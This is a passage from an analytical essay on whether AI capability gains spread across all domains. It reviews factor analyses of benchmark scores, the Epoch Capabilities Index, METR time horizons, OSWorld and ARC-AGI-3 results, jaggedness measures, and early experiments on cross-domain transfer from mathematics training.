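Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sides with Spearman. He argues that Thomson's theory is the same as Spearman's but reached from a different starting point, and that Thomson never claimed it described how the mind physically works. Someone who is strong in most of the small abilities in Thomson's model will do well on almost any test, and whether we call this general ability hardly matters for predicting their score on a new one. The distinction matters a great deal for improving scores, because Thomson's model would require work on many separate abilities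 instead of a single general one.

A third explanation, which psychologists call mutualism, is that abilities help one another develop. A child who reads well learns more from her mathematics textbook, so her reading and mathematics scores rise together even though the skills began separately. Mutualism would support the assumption that AI gains spread to every domain at once nearly as well as a single ability would, because gains in one ability would transfer to others.

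### One large factor in AI scores

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI by treating each model like a person taking a set of exams. An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. Later studies with more models have mostly found a single large factor.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The twelve tests covered reading, common sense, mathematics and knowledge of subjects such as law and health. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath it but found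 only one, which combined reading and knowledge. But a statistical model with the general factor alone fitted the scores badly.

The average correlation of 0.73 is much higher than people's, partly because AI models don't get tired and the tests had hundreds of questions, so chance affected the scores less. On the six shortest tests, the average fell to 0.63. The tests were also fairly alike, since all were in text and none involved space or shapes. But people's scores on verbal tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so similarity between tests probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In Thomson's terms, 0.73 would mean that each test draws on about 73% of the small abilities. That seems possible, since every test requires reading English and most are multiple choice.

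Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of a wider range of benchmarks, including computer use, games and video. The first component captured about half the variation in scores and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was weaker and of borderline statistical significance. It was associated with high scores on tasks where a model operates a computer and low scores on vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

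The first component's share depends a good deal on which tests go in:

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5, all in text | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 widely used benchmarks | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12, all in text | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, including video and games | About 50% |

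The methods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI also filled gaps in its table with estimates from similar models, which may have made the scores look more regular than they are. Still, its wide mixture of tests produced the lowest share, and adding tests of plumbing or of comforting the bereaved might well lower it further.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI correlated the rankings of models on different benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark. This is the best statistical evidence that AI abilities are correlated, though some pairs of benchmarks had only five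 models in common.

### Later models are better at everything

GPT-2, from 2019, does worse than any recent model on almost every test. A comparison that includes GPT-2 and recent models will show a high correlation between any two abilities that have improved since 2019, even if they are unrelated.

Suppose ability in mathematics and ability in law are entirely separate, but companies work on both, and scores in each rise by 20 points a year. Individual models typically score about 5 points above or below the trend, independently in the two subjects. The two scores would correlate at 0.92 among models released evenly over three years, but at only 0.25 among models from a single six-month period.

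Krakauer removed this effect from the 19 models in the table by comparing each score with the trend for the model's release date. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So release date explains part of the general factor in these models, but not most of it. At any given date, some models still score higher than others across the tests.

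Some of the remaining differences come from model size. Models range from under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to hundreds of billions, and larger ones tend to do better on most tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the average correlation between scores on 19 reasoning tasks dropped from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing the part of each score that model size could predict.

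A standard analysis of the same scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns's preferred analysis, which takes size into account and allows for scores flattening out near 0% and 100%, found two large factors instead, at 41% and 36%. Kearns attributes the dominant factor to size, but allowing only for the flattening gave almost the same split, at 41% and 37%. Some of the apparent generality may therefore come from fitting straight lines to curved relationships.

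Still, training a bigger model on more text does improve many abilities at once. More efficient algorithms work much like extra computing power, so automated researchers who find them might get the same broad improvement without more chips. But that improvement would be limited to the abilities the training data covers.

### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer also argues that AI models have become less alike in their strengths. He repeats the analysis for separate periods, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The first component's share was 92% between March 2023 and March 2024, when companies mostly built bigger versions of the same kind of network. It was 80% over the next six months. It fell to 64% after the arrival in September 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

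The last period contains only four models, so few that unrelated scores can easily seem related. Krakauer tested for this by shuffling the scores of the seven models in the previous period to remove any real connection. The first component still accounted for 64% or more of the variation in one shuffle out of twenty, and this would happen more often with four models. The 64% is therefore hardly evidence of anything, as Krakauer largely accepts.

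Krakauer puts more weight on a second comparison, which adds a benchmark of graduate-level science questions and has seven models in each period. In this comparison, the share fell from 92% to 77% before reasoning models appeared. He rules out the effect of later models being better at everything, because six months leaves little time for improvement. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months. In the example of mathematics and law, shortening the period from thirteen months to six would cut the correlation from 0.61 to 0.25 with no change in how the abilities are related. Some of the fall in the share could also be due to the shorter period.

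Krakauer also subtracts the first component and finds that the remaining scores are mostly negatively correlated, at −0.24 on average. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain one skill partly at the expense of another, but the subtraction produces such a result automatically. With five tests of nearly equal weight, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so the average correlation has to be close to −0.25. The pairs that remain positively correlated are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming. These may be real groups of skills, though Krakauer's own test finds no second factor that chance couldn't explain.

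### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimates of self-improvement, puts every model on one scale even if no two models took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness *a*, and assume that

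score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer finds the values of C, D and *a* that best match the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. (Epoch AI has since changed the units, so that GPT-5 scores 150.)

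Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. Their index still accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Claude models score higher than the index predicts on a software benchmark and lower on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models do the reverse. This pattern fits the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found later.

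The index can only be as general as the tests behind it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that people design benchmarks to separate the current best models from one another. Since 2024, most new benchmarks have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models, so each addition tilts the index towards those strengths. The essay suggests this could explain why the index seemed to speed up in 2024. By the same logic, an intelligence explosion confined to coding and mathematics could look general on the index if most of its newer benchmarks tested those two subjects.

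The essay also disputes the size of the units on the capability scale. Ho and colleagues' formula determines how much capability separates a score of 50% from one of 73%, and other curves fit the scores about as well. Using a different curve hardly changes the order of the models, but it does change the distances between them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research each extra point takes and how much more productive it makes researchers, so their estimates depend partly on the choice of curve.

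### People on the same scale

A single scale of ability can't rank people alongside AI models. Almost everyone can solve simple visual puzzles that many AI models fail, but most people do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions that models answer easily.

In September 2026, researchers therefore extended the index to four axes and treated nine groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the AI models:

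| Axis | Typical tests | Best AI models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, very hard mathematics | Above every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
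| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and common sense | Unknown, since nobody had given the main tests to recent models |

AI models' lead over people in science is partly due to breadth, since models have read about every science and no person has studied them all. On one set of graduate-level questions with four options each, the best model scored 95%, experts in the relevant field scored 81%, and highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Models trailed experts on visual puzzles, but the researchers calculated that they would catch up by spring 2027 if their recent rate of progress continued.

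The four-axis model is much better than a one-axis version at predicting scores that weren't used to fit it. But the data cover only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores for the average test-taker. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the one before. Even with these assumptions, four out of ten runs placed the groups of people differently from the rest, and in those four the best models were still behind the average person on visual puzzles.

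The assumption about new releases matters most here because it builds in some of the joint improvement that the all-domains assumption predicts. On the legacy axis, for example, recent AI systems get their positions from this assumption rather than from their scores. The model is reasonable evidence that AI systems and people have different ability profiles, but it can't show whether AI abilities rise together.

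The general factor in AI scores is therefore different from the one in human scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* expects AI benchmarks to distinguish poorly between people, and IQ tests to distinguish poorly between AI models. It attributes each common factor to the similarity of the test-takers, since human brains are much alike and so are large language models. The essay adds that a bat scientist would find human abilities just as uneven as AI's, with remarkable vision and terrible sonar.

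### The deep and contingent readings

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. On the "deep" reading, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. On the "contingent" reading, models have many unrelated abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

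AI's history has examples of both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text began to beat systems built for particular language tasks.

Correlations between scores look the same on either reading. Suppose three companies spend $1 billion, $2 billion and $3 billion on mathematics, and the same amounts on law. Each billion adds 10 points to the score in that subject and nothing to the other. The companies score 10, 20 and 30 in both subjects, a perfect correlation. The results could be identical if they had instead spent all their money on one general ability that raised both scores equally. The difference would appear only when a company stopped spending on law. Its law score would then stop rising on the contingent reading, but would continue to rise with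 mathematics on the deep reading.

To find out whether AI test scores reflect one general ability, researchers have to train a model in one domain and measure what happens in the others. Controlling for time isn't enough, because the richest company in any month may be ahead in every subject it pays for. Controlling for size isn't enough either, since companies with the most chips can also afford the most data.

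Two abilities can be correlated across a population even though practising one does little for the other. For example, the number of digits a person can repeat from memory correlates with general intelligence. Most people can repeat about seven, and memory athletes train themselves to repeat hundreds, but this training doesn't make them exceptional at everything else.

Correlations also don't measure how fast each ability improves. If mathematics scores rise from 0 to 100 over five years while nursing scores rise by two and a half points, the two can still correlate perfectly, because the model that leads in one leads in the other. This would satisfy Chalmers's condition that one capacity loosely tracks another. Progress could therefore be very uneven even with a perfect general factor.

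Epoch AI sees "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks where a model acts by itself, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it made no similar effort. If one ability determined every score, Anthropic should not have been able to produce this uneven profile. But the second component is small, and even a strong general ability would leave some room for specialisation.

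Companies' spending on training material for particular industries is better evidence. If models that became skilled in one field also became skilled in others, companies would have less reason to buy this material. They might still buy it to improve models a little faster, or because specialised training has broad benefits. Epoch AI also suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't easily tell which tests would be unusual for a model.

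Epoch AI expects that if the contingent reading is right, AI will keep improving at most things as long as investors fund the work, but every gain on every benchmark "must be paid for". In an intelligence explosion, automated researchers could do much of that work more cheaply, at least for jobs that people do at a computer, by writing practice problems and building simulated offices for other models to train in.

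## How fast AI has improved in different domains

To compare how fast AI improves in different domains, researchers need scores from several years on a scale that means the same thing in each domain. The best attempt so far uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR first estimated time horizons for software and research tasks, where they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July 2025, it extended the method to other domains.

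### Nine benchmarks on one scale

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many frontier models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people. METR assumes that an AI's odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. That factor averages about 1.8 on METR's own software tasks, so an AI with a 100-minute horizon would complete about 65% of 50-minute tasks, half of 100-minute tasks and about 35% of 200-minute tasks. When a benchmark publishes only an overall score, METR assumes the same factor and calculates the horizon that would produce that score. The result can be far off if the horizon is much longer or shorter than the benchmark's tasks.

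| Domain | Time horizon of the best models in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable, because METR used a different method | About 20 months |

AI improved fastest at contest mathematics, where its time horizon doubled about every three months. At that rate, the horizon grows about a hundredfold in 20 months, while the driving measure only doubles. But METR found no domain where progress was clearly slowing, and all the trends were consistent with exponential or slightly faster growth.

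Time horizons aren't a useful measure in every domain. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Because video length made so little difference, a horizon measured in minutes of video is almost meaningless, so METR left it out of the main comparison.

People who say that AI improves at everything could mean that all domains are at the same level, that they grow at the same rate, or that the weak ones eventually catch up. To see how different these are, suppose the software horizon starts at 100 minutes and doubles every four months, and the computer-use horizon starts at 2 minutes:

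| Pattern | Doubling time for computer use | Software horizon ÷ computer-use horizon after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal growth rates | 4 months | 50 | 50 |
| Delayed catch-up | 2 months | 6 | 0.8 |
| Widening gap | 20 months | 264 | 1,393 |

If AI were equally capable in every domain, its time horizons would always be the same across domains. METR's figures rule that out for 2025, but they fit fairly well with software and computer use improving at the same rate. The fiftyfold gap between the two is five to six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use is about two years behind software. METR had hardly any other domains with such short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether weak domains generally catch up or stagnate.

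An intelligence explosion could shorten the delay even if growth rates stayed equal across domains. If every doubling took one month instead of four, a domain fifty times behind would catch up to the leader's current level in less than six months. But this applies only to domains that also speed up, and the all-domains assumption is that every domain does.

### Whether computer use caught up

OSWorld is a benchmark in which an AI operates a desktop computer, usually by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. People completed 72% of the original tasks. In July 2025 the best score for a model without extra tools was 43.9%, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, and an agent that could also run code 90.2%. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, corrected more than 300 problems in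 it after the human test, so the comparison with people is approximate.

AI now matches people at using a computer on this test, where tasks take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the same group, has 108 tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours. One is filing an expense claim, which requires the AI to follow a tutorial, read messy receipts, trace an order through email and bank records, and react to a message that arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the short tasks but only 20.6% of the long ones.

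METR's method can turn these scores into rough time horizons, if we treat every task as having the median length and use the factor of 1.8:

| Test | Model | Tasks completed | Rough time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Claude Sonnet 4, July 2025 | 43.9% | 1.5 minutes |
| Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.8, by June 2026 | 83.5% | 13 minutes |
| Long tasks | Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | 20.6% | 20 minutes |

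The two tests give similar horizons for Claude Opus 4.8, and the growth since July 2025 corresponds to a doubling every three to four months. Software horizons grew at about the same pace, increasing about sixfold in nine months, or doubling every three and a half months, according to a January 2026 note from METR. By May 2026 the longest horizons were at the limit of what METR could measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the best software horizon was around 16 hours that spring, it was 50 to 75 times longer than the one for computer use.

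So AI seems to have improved at computer use about as fast as at software, but it is still behind. The calculation is crude, and a different assumption about how quickly success falls with task length could change the horizons severalfold. Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty in computer use, since *OSWorld 2.0* found that AI agents often fail at tasks that people find easy.

Progress may have sped up since June. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7% of the long tasks, which would mean a horizon of about an hour. Tripling in three months would be fast enough to close the gap with software. But Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run, so we can't tell how much of the gain is real.

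The reasons for failure have also changed. The original *OSWorld* paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Agents now click well, but they forget constraints, miss new messages and guess when they should ask the user. They also spend less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. Better vision alone would therefore not have been enough for them to catch up. *StateAct* raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the long tasks from 20.6% to 26.9% by giving it access to the state of programs as well as the screen, and handing parts of the job to new copies of the model that had less to keep track of.

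### One release, unequal gains

Successive models from one company offer a more direct comparison, because they arrive with the same research behind them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra less than two months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores for both:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
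| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Long computer tasks, with partial credit (OSWorld 2.0) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Health (HealthBench Professional) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| Life sciences (LifeSciBench) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The score almost tripled in scientific computing and rose by less than half a point in the life sciences. We can't compare the points directly, since the last 40% of one test may be much harder than the last 40% of another and may include faulty questions. OpenAI also chose which tests to report. Still, an improvement in a single underlying ability should have raised the life-science score more, unless something specific to that test limited the gain. Two months is too short to tell whether biology would have caught up without more work on it.

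### Puzzles, mathematics and forecasting

The biggest recent change came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games with no instructions, in which players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win. People can solve all of the games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported that frontier models scored below 1%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* showed scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2.

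Those scores depend heavily on how the model and the game exchange information. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. The other setup uses features from the model's developer that preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard setup in September and 99.9% with the developer's. With the developer's setup, the model scored more than 96% even at the lowest level of reasoning effort.

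Scores on the standard setup have continued to rise. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), and gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). So models improved a great deal in eight months, though the difference between 70% and 100% comes from the setup around the model. OpenAI had already shown the effect of setup with an older model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize also cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

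Progress in mathematics has clearly sped up. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. But this count doesn't measure AI's ability. If many problems are about equally hard, a moderate improvement in AI could be enough to solve many of them at once.

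Forecasting is a better example of a domain where AI was weak and has caught up with people. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025 and by 0.26 points in summer 2026, which is a statistical tie. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Questions about politics and business are very different from proofs, so these results are evidence for broad improvement. They don't show whether the improvement came from better general reasoning or from work on forecasting itself.

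Models also still make mistakes on questions that almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when the test required consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

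That 73% is a share of the mistakes, not an error rate, and a model that is right 97% of the time makes few mistakes. Models are also not weak at every visual task. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly judged which objects were within a given distance 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people, although the two groups answered partly different questions. Most comparisons treat vision as one domain, but counting mugs and estimating distances have clearly not improved together.

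### Cars and household robots

Physical tasks have the least data and probably the slowest progress. METR estimates that Tesla's driving software improves by 0.6 doublings a year, or about 50% annually. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes much faster growth in the use of driverless taxis. In 2025 the American company Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week, and Apollo Go, in China, completed 11 million rides, 175% more than the year before.

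These figures are consistent with METR's, because a company can nearly triple its rides by buying more cars and opening in new cities, without any improvement in the driving. Most of the services also operate in good weather, and staff can help remotely. But the figures show that AI can become useful on a large scale even in a domain where progress is slow, once it is reliable enough.

Robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford HAI, compared with 89.4% on a standard set of simulated ones. METR's January note estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A slightly later Claude model had a software horizon of nearly five hours, with an uncertainty range of under two hours to more than twenty. Each robot figure is a single measurement, so they show that household work is far behind but not how fast it is improving.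 If the simulated score rises and the real one doesn't, the skill isn't transferring even between two versions of the same task.

### A single number for unevenness

If weak domains are catching up, jaggedness should shrink. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. They work at Google DeepMind, and their index compares a model with people on each task:

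*z* = (model's score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of human scores.

A *z* of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the human average, better than about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. Morris and colleagues cap *z* at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that a few extreme results don't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's *z* values across all tasks. J is 0 if the model has the same *z* on every task.

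Their example uses two Gemini models on a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles:

| Model | *z* in mathematics | *z* on visual puzzles | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, both values are about 1.5 away from the average, so J is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, both are 0.91 away, so J is 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved more at the weaker one, as we would expect if weak areas were catching up.

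With only two tasks, however, J is half the gap between them. Replacing the visual puzzles with housework could easily have reversed the trend. The human comparison groups also differ, since people who enter mathematics competitions are much better at it than the average person. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers as an illustration of the method and leave proper measurement to later research.

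The cap can make a model look smoother while it becomes more uneven. Suppose one model has *z* values of 3 and 0, and its successor has 10 and 1.5. The gap has grown from 3 to 8.5, but the cap reduces the 10 to 3, so J falls from 1.5 to 0.75.

The tests themselves set a lower cap. People average 6.24 out of 15 on the mathematics competition, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so no model can get a *z* above 2.50. The maximum on the visual puzzles is 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both would have a J of 0.47, even if it could also prove famous conjectures but could barely solve the puzzles. Much of the apparent smoothing between successive models may therefore come from tests that have become too easy.

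Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge the opposite view, that it is temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system will teach itself whatever it lacks. An index of this kind could help settle the question only if it covered many tasks and left room for scores to rise.

### Whether a threshold has appeared

In some accounts of an intelligence explosion, AI crosses a threshold, after which every ability improves quickly. An earlier argument was about whether abilities improve suddenly as models get larger. As Morris and colleagues recount, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in 2022 that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden improvements came from how researchers scored the tests.

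Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as a success only if all ten are right:

| Accuracy on each step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improved steadily, although the right-hand column alone makes the ability seem to appear suddenly at around 80%. The jump in completed tasks matters in practice, because a person who needs an expense claim filed gains little from nine correct steps out of ten. But it isn't evidence of a sudden change inside the model, let alone one that affects other domains. *OSWorld 2.0* shows how much results can depend on the scoring method, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial credit and 20.6% without it.

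The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores looks more like a real threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Its successor gained less than three points on the older test and about 55 on the newer one, in the standard setup. ARC Prize noticed that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, so its results tend to be all or nothing. Smaller models have yet to cross this apparent threshold. One that Thinking Machines released in November 2026 scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. If this is a threshold, it doesn't apply to every domain, because GPT-5.6 Sol's successor hardly improved on the life-science test.

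A threshold could also show up as faster progress after some date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well they predicted the rest. These included a straight line, an exponential, and a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the most extreme models of an intelligence explosion.

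Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit for each was two straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means steady doubling. Other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the data can't show whether the faster pace is constant or still increasing.

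This acceleration probably came from a new training method that people developed and applied to reasoning models, rather than from AI taking over its own improvement. It also seems to have been narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies focused their efforts and a program can check the answers. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up at all.

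Progress on WeirdML, a programming test, stayed on a single straight line, which supports this caution. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't trained them much for such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. Even so, a change that didn't show up on a programming test is weak evidence for a threshold beyond which progress speeds up in every domain.

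### Which pattern fits

AI is clearly not equally capable in every domain, since the same few years produced systems that are superhuman at mathematics and robots that fail at most housework. Progress in software and computer use up to mid-2026 is consistent with equal growth rates, but driving has improved several times more slowly. The gains from GPT-6 Astra also varied too much between fields to suggest a common rate, at least over a few months.

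If delayed catch-up means reaching the human level, it has clearly happened in some domains, including short computer tasks, forecasting, the ARC games and the visual puzzles in Morris and colleagues' table. Catching up with AI's best domains is much harder. Forecasting systems now match professionals, but AI has meanwhile advanced much further in mathematics, so the gap between the two domains may not have narrowed.

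The clearest cases of catch-up all involve work that a model can do entirely on a computer. They also happened while people were directing the research and companies were paying to improve many skills at once. Critics of the all-domains assumption have repeatedly picked out weaknesses that disappeared within a year or two, as its defenders can fairly point out. But when engineers worked to fix a weakness, its disappearance doesn't show that progress in AI research would have fixed it anyway. For household robots, there isn't yet enough data to distinguish slow growth from catch-up that hasn't started.

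### How the choice of tests biases the comparison

METR explained in a January note that benchmark developers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. A domain where no progress is in sight attracts fewer tests, so it is missing from the graphs, and the remaining domains look as if they all improve quickly. METR makes the same point about its own nine benchmarks. This selection bias favours the assumption that capability gains spread to every domain at once.

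Researchers also prefer benchmark tasks that are cheap to run and that a program can score, and companies can use the same kind of task for training. Models therefore get the most practice at the kind of work benchmarks measure. METR found that even within software, AI did considerably worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

Some tests are built around AI's current weaknesses, which at first makes AI look more uneven than it is on most work. ARC-AGI-3 uses games meant to be easy for people and hard for AI systems, and Kelly and colleagues looked for questions where a failure would be surprising. Scores on such tests start low and can hardly fall, so their later rise can exaggerate how quickly AI's weaknesses disappear in general.

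Researchers also stop using tests once models do well on them. When scores on the two-minute computer tasks approached 90%, researchers replaced them with hour-long tasks, and the same model that had seemed close to mastering computer use then seemed to have barely started. Whether a gap appears to persist or close therefore depends on whether someone follows only the newest tests or only the old ones.

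The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and METR says the benchmarks it used barely test the main skills of either. A fairer comparison would draw tasks from a broad list of work activities and repeat them every year, whether or not AI was making progress. Morris and colleagues mention one such list, a US government database of 232 work activities, but scoring how well a model calms a frightened patient would take far more time and money than checking a proof.

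## Experiments on whether training in one domain improves others

An experiment can show whether progress in one subject helps another, which correlated test scores can't. Researchers train a copy of a model on mathematics only, then test the copy and the original on law. The two models differ only in the mathematical training, so any real difference between their law scores is transfer from mathematics to law.

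Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text and picks up most of its knowledge. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. Most transfer experiments change only fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, because repeating pretraining would cost too much. These experiments therefore measure what a little extra training adds to a model that has already been trained on a good deal of text about other domains, such as law.

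### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other domains. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on Alibaba's mid-sized model Qwen3-14B. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's solutions to a set of mathematical problems, and another by reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward for each correct final answer.

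| Average score (%) | Original | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, following instructions and spotting false statements | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all three groups of scores, while fine-tuning cut scores in the last group by more than half. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much less than fine-tuning did, which may be why the model lost less of its earlier ability.

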